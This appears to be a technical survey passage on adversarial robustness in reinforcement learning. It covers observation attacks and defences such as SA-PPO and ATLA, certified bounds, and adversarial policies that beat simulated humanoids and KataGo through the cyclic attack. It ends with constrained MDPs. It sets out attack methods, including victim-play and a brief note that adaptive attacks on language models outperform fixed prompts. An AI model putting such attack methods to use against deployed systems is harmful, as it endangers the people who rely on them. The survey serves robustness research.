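To be sure of earning 100 from room 2, the robot has to stay no matter what it observes. If any observation might make it move, the adversary could show it that one. But a robot that always stays earns nothing from room 1, where tossing a coin is worth 50. No single policy is best from all three rooms, so the usual method of improving a policy state by state until it is best everywhere fails. An engineer who knows where the robot starts can still look for the policy that does best from there.

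The result concerns stationary policies, which apply the same rule to the current observation at every step. Memory can help, because successive false observations may be inconsistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues solved a small grid world exactly, using a table instead of a neural network, and then let an adversary report a neighbouring square in place of the true one. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap, so such failures are not always caused by the neural network. A policy with eight memory states, computed against the same adversary, earned almost the full return. However, such calculations are feasible only for small problems, and the adversary was not adapted to the new policy.

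Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that counterexamples like the three rooms are unusual. They assume that the best action in $s$ is also the best action for every observation in $B(s)$. Under this assumption they prove that an optimal robust policy exists, needs neither memory nor randomness, and is the same policy that is optimal without an adversary. Robustness would then not reduce nominal return. The three rooms violate the assumption because the adversary can make a room the agent should leave look like one where it should stay.

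They also argue that states which violate the assumption are rare. Apart from states near a sudden jump in value, these are the states within $\epsilon$ of a tie between two best actions. This is plausible for small budgets, but if values change smoothly, there must be a tie wherever the best action switches. For the delivery robot the tie is at $p = 1/12$, so an attacker with a limit of 0.03 can change the best action whenever $p$ is between about 0.053 and 0.113. If $p$ varied evenly between 0 and 0.20 from day to day, that would be 30% of days. The robot never loses more than 1.44 on a trip, because the two routes are worth nearly the same when $p$ is close to 1/12. The assumption matters more where a small step can lead to disaster, as at the edge of a loading dock.

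Ordinary training clearly doesn't produce robust agents, although it should if the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Deep Q-learning reduces the average error in the Bellman equation. They construct a problem in which a Q function can be very accurate on average but still have a badly wrong value close to almost every state, where an attacker can find it. Keeping the largest error small rules this out, and "infinity" in the paper's title refers to this largest error. It is hard to compute, so their algorithm minimises a substitute. On four Atari games, the resulting agents earned nearly the same return with and without a ten-step PGD attack.

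### Making the policy smooth

Attacking the agent during training, so that it learns from corrupted episodes, often fails as a defence. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents under a gradient attack on half of the training steps. With no attack at test time, their return was 174 on Hopper and −11 on Walker2d, compared with 3,168 and 4,620 for plain PPO. A similar defence on Pong reduced the agent's score without an attack from 21 to 10, and the agent still lost every game 21–0 under a PGD attack.

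Their alternative is to make the policy act almost the same way across all of $B(s)$. The justification is a bound on how much return an attack can take away:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

$V_\pi$ is the policy's value without an attack and $\tilde{V}_\pi$ is its value under the worst attack. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 if the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities for both observations and 1 if it never chooses the same action. The factor $\alpha$ depends on the discount factor and the largest reward, but not on the policy. Making the policy smoother therefore limits how much an attack can reduce its value.

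For PPO, which usually draws continuous actions from a bell curve around an average action, training adds a penalty to each update:

1. Run the policy and collect the states it visits.
2. For each state, search $B(s)$ for the observation that changes the average action the most.
3. Square that change, scale it by the variance of the policy's own random noise, and add up the results over all the states.
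4. Multiply the sum by a weight $\kappa$, add it to the usual PPO loss and update the network.

The search can't start by following the gradient from the true state, because the change in action is zero there and so is its gradient. One version adds random noise so that the search can leave that state. Another calculates an upper limit on the change and reduces that limit instead. For Q-networks, the penalty applies when some observation in $B(s)$ makes another action's value close to or higher than that of the action the agent would normally choose.

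This worked much better than training on corrupted episodes. Zhang and colleagues call the PPO version SA-PPO. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 numbers in its observation, SA-PPO raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074 and the nominal return from 5,271 to 6,624. The Q-network version won every game of Pong 21–0, even under PGD.

A smooth policy can still choose bad actions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, it should take the wider bridge. A smoothness penalty makes the agent's choice more consistent but does not favor the wider bridge, because the penalty does not account for what happens after the action.

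Too much smoothness also prevents the agent from reacting to real differences between states. At the largest weight Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper, the nominal return was only 1,436.

### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Training against an adversary that plans can teach the agent to choose the wider bridge. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with their attack, aims to do this. As in RARL, the algorithm updates one network while keeping the other fixed. On the agent's turn, it receives only the corrupted observations, and PPO updates it to raise its return. On the adversary's turn, it proposes a change to each observation, the algorithm cuts the change down to fit within $B(s)$, and PPO updates the adversary to lower the agent's return.

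The agent in RARL observes the true state, so against a fixed adversary it faces an ordinary MDP and needs no memory. Because the agent in ATLA cannot see the true state, Zhang and colleagues also tried the method with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

They attacked each agent with random noise, three gradient-based attacks, a black-box attack, and their own learned adversary. Counting different settings separately, each agent faced hundreds of adversaries. The table gives the average return with no attack, followed by the average under the most damaging attack. The number after each task is the budget $\epsilon$, in the units of the normalised observations. Each entry comes from the agent with median robustness out of 21 training runs.

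| Training method | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | Ant (0.15) | HalfCheetah (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| PPO trained under a gradient attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
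| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four tasks. The paper's text says ATLA did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but its results show the reverse. With memory, ATLA did better than SA-PPO on those two tasks but still did worse on the others, especially Ant. Memory made little difference to agents that trained without an adversary.

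Adding the smoothness penalty to ATLA with memory gave the best return under attack on every task, although its lead on Walker2d was negligible. This suggests that the two defences address different weaknesses. The smoothness penalty makes the network less sensitive to altered observations, which matters most on Ant, where an attacker can alter 111 numbers, while ATLA changes the policy's objective. The combination also avoided most of the loss in unattacked return that the smoothness penalty caused on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the combined agent still lost nearly half of its return under attack.

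### How weak attacks flatter a defence

The choice of attack can determine whether an agent appears robust. In 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, a plain PPO agent on Walker2d earned a return of 4,620 with no attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,589 under a gradient attack that used the value function from the agent's own training. The Robust Sarsa attack reduced its return to 914. Tests with only random noise and the gradient attack would have suggested that the agent needed no defence.

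The same thing happens with defended agents. On Walker2d, SA-PPO lost about 15% of its return under Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack available when Zhang and colleagues designed the method. It lost 35% under the learned adversary introduced the following year.

A gradient attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's robustness. It uses the gradient of a value function to find harmful observations. If that function is inaccurate, or so jagged that its gradient is uninformative, the attack searches in the wrong direction and misses harmful observations. An agent trained against such an attack therefore practises on disturbances that are barely harmful.

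A learned adversary can also fail to find the worst attack, so the attacked returns in the table are upper bounds on the agents' worst-case returns. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Liang and colleagues that degraded robust agents' performance further by linking its disturbances over time.

### Worst-case values without an attacker

ATLA needs about twice as many steps in the environment as ordinary training, because the adversary has to collect experience of its own. In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed a method called WocaR-RL that does without a second agent. Nakanishi and colleagues explain that it learns an additional Q function for the worst case. For a policy that picks one action per observation, such a function satisfies

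$$Q_w(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s')} Q_w\big(s', \pi(\hat{s})\big).$$

At each next state, the algorithm finds the actions the policy could take for some observation in $B(s')$ and uses the lowest of their values. It then trains the policy on a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values. This can steer an agent towards the wide bridge, because the value of the narrow one accounts for the falls that a false observation could cause. The algorithm needs only the agent's ordinary experience to learn both functions. Nie and colleagues' method for disturbed actions uses the same idea.

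Much of robot learning relies on off-policy algorithms, which need less new experience because they reuse data from earlier versions of the policy. ATLA doesn't fit them well because its adversary has to learn from a fixed agent, whereas an off-policy agent changes constantly and its stored data comes from many past versions. WocaR-RL works off-policy when there are only a few discrete actions, but Nakanishi and colleagues found no demonstration of it with continuous actions.

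Their own method, virtual alternative training (VALT), fills this gap. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its value function is the negative of the agent's worst-case value function. VALT can therefore work out the adversary's best move from the agent's Q function alone, without training the adversary.

To make this calculation manageable, Nakanishi and colleagues replace the strict minimum with a softer one. The adversary pays a penalty for moving away from a uniform random choice within $B(s)$. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the usual bonus for random behaviour is left out, the best adversary shows each allowed observation with probability

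$$\nu(\hat{s}|s) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Observations that lead to low-value actions become more likely. A small $\beta$ brings the adversary close to the worst case, while a large $\beta$ makes it almost random. The designer can therefore adjust the agent's caution without changing $B(s)$.

### Certified bounds

An agent that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the outcome.

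Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to bound a network's outputs when its observations may be corrupted. It starts with the range of values each number in the observation can take, then calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ have midpoints $c$ and can vary by $r$ either way, the outputs have midpoints $Wc + b$ and can vary by at most $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a function that never decreases, so applying it to both ends of each range gives the new range. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit on each action's Q value. If the chosen action's lower limit is above every other action's upper limit, no allowed attack can change the choice.

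Suppose the moisture sensor reads 0.05 and could be off by 0.01. The ramp's value, $8 - 48p$, then lies between 5.12 and 6.08. The long route is worth 4, so the robot is certain to choose the ramp. If the reading could be off by 0.04, the lower limit would fall to 3.68, which is below 4, and the choice could not be certified.

The intervals are often wider than they need to be. If two units inside a network both equal the same reading, between 0.04 and 0.06, their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent and puts the difference anywhere between −0.02 and 0.02. This extra width builds up over many layers, so certificates are usually weak unless the network is also trained to keep the intervals narrow. RADIAL, a method from 2021, does this by penalising overlap between the interval for the chosen action and those for the alternatives.

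Zhang and colleagues used a related technique, convex relaxation, to certify their Q-networks for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. They certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. An uncertified action may still withstand every attack of that size. The RoadRunner agent earned as much under a 50-step PGD attack as it did without one.

Guaranteeing most of an agent's actions does not always guarantee its return. In Pong, no attack can change any action, so the return is safe too. In BankHeist, an episode of 1,000 decisions would contain about 16 without a certificate. If an attack could switch each of those between two actions, there would be 65,536 possible sequences. The first changed action would already take the agent into states outside the certified episode. Zhang and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing the return is infeasible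 for most tasks.

Their bound on the lost return does cover whole episodes, but it becomes useless when the agent looks far ahead. Its factor is

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute terms. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 10 and $\alpha$ is 182. If attacks can change the action probabilities by at most 1%, the agent loses no more than 1.82. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return rises to 100, but $\alpha$ rises to 19,802. The same 1% then gives a limit of 198, which is more than the agent could ever lose.

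Randomised smoothing takes a different approach. The agent adds random noise of its own to each observation before acting. A small change by an attacker then makes little difference to the distribution of what the policy receives. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent takes a certain action with probability $q$ when there is no attack. If the attacker can move the observation by a distance of at most $r$, the probability is still at least

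$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, so an attack that changes thousands of pixels slightly can use up a large budget.

Li and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2022) and Kumar and colleagues (2022) with bringing randomised smoothing to reinforcement learning. For a whole episode, $q$ becomes the probability that the return exceeds some target, and $r$ becomes the attacker's total budget, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes at each step. An attacker who can move every observation by $\epsilon$ has a total budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer.

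For example, suppose $\sigma$ is ten times $\epsilon$ and the agent reaches its target in 99% of undisturbed episodes. The guaranteed probability of reaching it under attack is then 98.7% for a one-step episode, 91% for 100 steps, 63% for 400 steps and 20% for 1,000 steps. More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but it would make the observations less useful and could reduce the nominal return. The guarantee applies only to the agent with the added noise, and engineers have to estimate $q$ from many trial episodes. According to Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues proposed a new smoothing strategy in 2024 because earlier work had overestimated robustness.

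### Brightness, blur and rotation

Both the certificates and the training methods depend on $B(s)$, which usually allows a tiny change to every pixel. Many ordinary changes to an image fall outside $B(s)$. Brightening the screen slightly or tilting the camera by one degree produces an image that looks almost the same to a person, but many pixels change by more than 1/255.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents on six such changes: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifts of a pixel or two, a change of perspective, and compression artefacts. None requires knowledge of the agent. On ordinary agents in five games, they usually did about as much damage as a standard adversarial attack, and sometimes more. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees caused 99.7% of the largest possible loss in score.

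The paper then compares ordinary training with two defences, RADIAL and the Q-network version of the smoothness penalty, on BankHeist and Pong. When the observations were changed as strongly as they were for the ordinary agents, nearly every agent collapsed, however it was trained. The clearest exception was in BankHeist, where blur reduced performance by 0.3% for the agent trained with the smoothness penalty and by 98.3% for the ordinary agent. In Pong, the reductions were 80.5% and 100%, respectively.

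Korkmaz bases the claim that the defended agents are less robust on a second set of tests, which varied the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Across a wide range of strengths, the ordinary agents held up better. In one case, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the value of every pixel made the defended agent's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary agent. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, that is 3 to 20 times the defence's budget, so the result doesn't contradict any certificate. But it shows that training for one kind of disturbance can make an agent worse at handling another. The evidence covers two games and two defences for Q-networks, and the defended agents held up better against blur.

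An earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), offers a possible explanation. It computed the smallest image changes that would alter an agent's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For agents with the smoothness penalty, these changes were concentrated in low spatial frequencies, meaning broad patterns that vary gradually across the image, while those for ordinary agents contained more fine, speckled detail. Brightness and contrast changes are also broad, so the penalty may have shifted the agents' weaknesses toward such changes instead of eliminating them.

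The same study reports that attacks changed the defended agents' actions within the certified budget of 1/255. This is possible in RoadRunner and BankHeist, where some actions had no certificate. In Freeway, however, Zhang and colleagues had certified every action of their agent, and an attack within the budget cannot change a correctly certified action. Korkmaz therefore most likely attacked an agent from a different training run, or one trained with the PGD version of the penalty, which gave no certified actions in any of the four games.

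Li and colleagues cite the 2023 findings as evidence that even the most robust agents remain vulnerable to changes designed without knowledge of the policy. This claim is weaker than Korkmaz's, and the tests at fixed strengths are enough to support it.

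## Training against opponents that learn to exploit the agent

An attacker often has no access to an agent's sensors. A pedestrian, for example, can't edit the pixels in a self-driving car's camera image, but can change what the image shows by stepping into the road. An adversarial policy is an opponent that has learned to exploit an agent, called the victim, in this way. It takes only actions that any opponent could take, and picks those that lead the victim to make mistakes.

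### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to exploit simulated humanoid robots. They kept the victim's policy fixed, as engineers usually do once they have tested a safety-critical system. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP and needs no access to the internals of the victim's network. The same is true of the learned attacks on observations, but here the adversary acts by making moves in the game.

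The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, practising against older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps with PPO and earned a reward only for winning. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

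The strategy was less reliable in sumo, where a robot that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did.

The victims had never met an opponent that behaved like this, so they might have lost just because it was unfamiliar. To check, Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo. In a third game, a penalty shootout, they won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity may explain much of the losses there.

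A second test hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the opponent's reported body position at a typical starting pose. This made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, which won 78% of the time instead of 47%. But against the adversary, the runner went from losing 86% of the time to winning 99%. The adversary could still physically block the runner as much as before, so its earlier wins had come from its effect on what the runner observed.

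The delivery robot illustrates why random opponents miss such weaknesses. Suppose a rival robot can park in any of 1,000 spots near the ramp. Five of them make the delivery robot swerve, which raises its chance of a fall from 0.05 to 0.20. If the rival parks at random, the ramp is worth 5.56 on average, barely less than the usual 5.6. If the rival learns to park in one of those five spots, the ramp is worth −1.6.

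Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, the runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Mixing ordinary blockers into the training mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48%. The researchers also trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and they won at least as often as the first one had. Retraining may therefore have fixed the original confusion but left the runner open to a more physical attack.

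### Beating KataGo

These robots were clumsy, and a more capable agent might not have had these weaknesses. Self-play also gives some reason for optimism, because in idealised form it converges to a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent can do better than it would against perfect play. Self-play with neural networks has no such guarantee.

Go is a good test because programs play it far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

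KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, combines a neural network with a search. The network outputs likely good moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training the network to predict the moves that the search ranks highest.

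Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked it with a method they call victim-play:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't come to imitate the victim.
4. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

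The adversary must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it cannot read the network's weights or compute gradients through it.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack against the patched program.

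The second adversary found a much deeper weakness, now known as the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, but it tends to play elsewhere as if it were comfortably ahead, as the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes. Eventually the adversary captures the ring.

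This adversary won 97% of games against the original network at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% at 10 million visits. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attack also worked on other Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand. Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained a similar adversary against a replica of AlphaZero, on which KataGo's method is based. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 65% of games at 800 visits.

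An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against the victim than against a perfect player. If the players alternate colours and there are no draws, two perfect players would each win half their games. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. If training finds no successful adversary, the victim's exploitability could still be high.

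### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers tested three ways to remove the weakness.

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions based on the attack. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more positions that KataGo misjudged.

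The second defence alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new victim. The larger share of adversarial games was chosen to put robustness ahead of ordinary playing strength.

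The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so the network might evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

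The table gives the results. Compute is the total used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the total used to train the victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original KataGo (2022) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
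| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
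| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from an early non-cyclic version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from an early non-cyclic version | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from the original cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic, not retrained | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

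### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The first two defences worked very well against a fixed attack, meaning one that does not change in response to the defence. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. In the nine-round series, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries.

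Neither defence stopped an adaptive attack, in which the adversary trains against the defended victim. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found in its tests of attacker-defender training that adaptive attacks on language models also generally succeed more often than attacks that use a fixed set of prompts.

Most of the successful attacks on Go programs were variations of the cyclic attack. They differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. One of the new adversaries started from an early version that had never learned the cyclic attack, but it still discovered the attack during training.

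The gift attack was the exception. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then has to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that recapture illegal, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves superko forbids. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary, even at 65,536 visits.

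More search helped the nine-round victim much more against some adversaries than against others. The first fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the victim searched eight times as much. The last adversary in the series still won 42% of the time, down from 59%, when the victim searched 16 times as much. A defence that looks strong against one adaptive attack may therefore be weak against another.

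The defences made attacks take more compute, but only when the victim searched a lot. At 256 visits, a fresh adversary won over 60% of games against the nine-round victim after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, its win rate got no higher than 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary reached 97% against the undefended network after 2,223. The last adversary in the series did better at high search, but training it and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days in total.

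The compute percentages make the attacks look less demanding than they were, because they compare each adversary with the victim's entire training, most of which went into learning to play Go. The nine-round victim took about 6,600 more GPU-days to train than the original network, mainly because of the adversaries it trained against. The fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the victim's total but about a fifth of this extra compute. The attack still took much less compute than the defence, but an individual with one graphics card would need almost four years to train the adversary.

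The nine-round victim also became a weaker player, losing 66% of its games to the original network when both programs used 4,096 visits. A perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so this trade-off came from the training method and is not inherent to the game.

The transformer result shows that a program without convolutions can have the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer and loses to human amateurs, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. The result is weak evidence of how much compute an attack needs, because the victim trained for only 563 GPU-days. Retraining the adversary against it took about 410 GPU-days, on top of the 2,223 already used.

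Tseng and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't depend on compute. A program is human-robust if an ordinarily skilled person could not take over at any point in its games and reliably get a much better result. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it.

### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays itself meets an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If neither side tries to build a ring around a living group, neither learns to punish the mistake. This would explain why so many Go programs, which all learn in roughly the same way, share the weakness.

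But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had plenty and still failed on slightly different rings. Wu gives a fuller account in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players use rules of thumb to judge whether a surrounded empty point, or eye, will keep a group alive. One common rule is to check who controls the corners around the eye. It works for ordinary groups but can fail when a group loops back on itself. Wu believes the network has learned patterns of this kind and applies them to rings because it has seen so few.

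Adding training examples helps only with similar cases. In Go, the right move in a fight around a ring of stones can depend on the number of liberties, which liberties the two sides share, the size of the eyes and the number of groups involved. Ten such features with three relevant values each would combine in 59,049 ways. A network seems to need examples from across the whole range, whereas a person can learn the general idea from a few.

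Wu earlier theorized that KataGo counts liberties by a method that works for branching groups but fails on loops. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that this can't be the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Nobody has yet established exactly what the network computes.

The two explanations are compatible. Self-play determines which positions the network learns from, and the network's ability to generalise determines how many it needs. The nine-round experiment suggests that generalisation is the harder problem, but it is not decisive because the victim still practised against a narrow range of opponents. Each adversary started from the previous one, and they all used cyclic attacks.

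### Proposed remedies

One option is to train against a much larger collection of attacks. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, but finding new ones takes a lot. In the nine-round series, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Faster methods might change this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations where an agent can be exploited, without training an adversary. But if Wu is right about the number of possible rings, even a very large collection will leave the agent vulnerable to some attacks unless the network also learns to generalise better.

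Populations of opponents could provide more variety during training, as they did for some simulated robots. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a pool of policies and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of the others. A policy that discovered the cyclic attack would join the pool, and later policies would have to train against it. This depends on training finding the attack, which required thousands of GPU-days for victim-play against a single frozen opponent.

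Other methods aim directly at an equilibrium. DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2022, approximates one in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go. By definition, no opponent could exploit an agent that played an exact equilibrium, but an agent that played an approximate one could still have rare weaknesses like KataGo's, which only a test with a trained adversary would reveal. Tseng and colleagues suggested both PSRO and DeepNash as possible defences but did not test either.

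They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while an adversary searches for a weakness. This would make victim-play harder, since the attack relies on a frozen victim. But engineers freeze safety-critical systems because an agent that changes after testing may develop faults that the tests could not have found.

### KataGo in 2026

Wu says in the March 2026 interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because of the examples added by hand, but he considers the weakness unsolved as a research problem. Similar repairs continue. A Go player interviewed by Lantz in *go lives* describes an online group that collects positions KataGo misevaluates so that the program can train on them.

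A newer design, ResTNet, combines convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that it reduced the cyclic adversary's chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. An earlier version, *ResTNet* (2024), states that this figure comes from 24 games containing circular patterns. The result therefore measures resistance to a known attack, and a new adversary trained against ResTNet might do much better.

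KataGo is also moving to transformers. According to its training site, the first release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and on 25 August the project uploaded its first transformer networks and prepared to switch self-play to them. These networks are stronger than the earlier ones for the same amount of computation. No one seems to have published a test of them against a newly trained adversary, and the result for Tseng and colleagues' transformer gives little reason to expect the new architecture alone to protect them from cyclic attacks.

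## Limiting expected harm through constrained optimisation

Training against disturbances and opponents protects an agent's return, but it doesn't limit harm that the reward leaves out or that other rewards outweigh. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, gives harm a signal of its own. At each step the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a safety cost $c_t$. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is within a budget $d$:

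$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

If there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can solve the constrained problem exactly. Larger problems need approximate methods that learn from experience. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained RL as the standard way to formulate safe exploration, and most experiments now limit expected total cost.

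### A budget instead of a penalty

Suppose the delivery robot's owners allow falls on at most 2% of trips. In nominal conditions the robot falls on 5% of its trips down the ramp, so it can take the ramp on 40% of trips. Its return is then

$$0.4 \times 5.6 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.64,$$

compared with 5.6 if it always took the ramp and 4 if it never did. The best policy has to randomise between the routes, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

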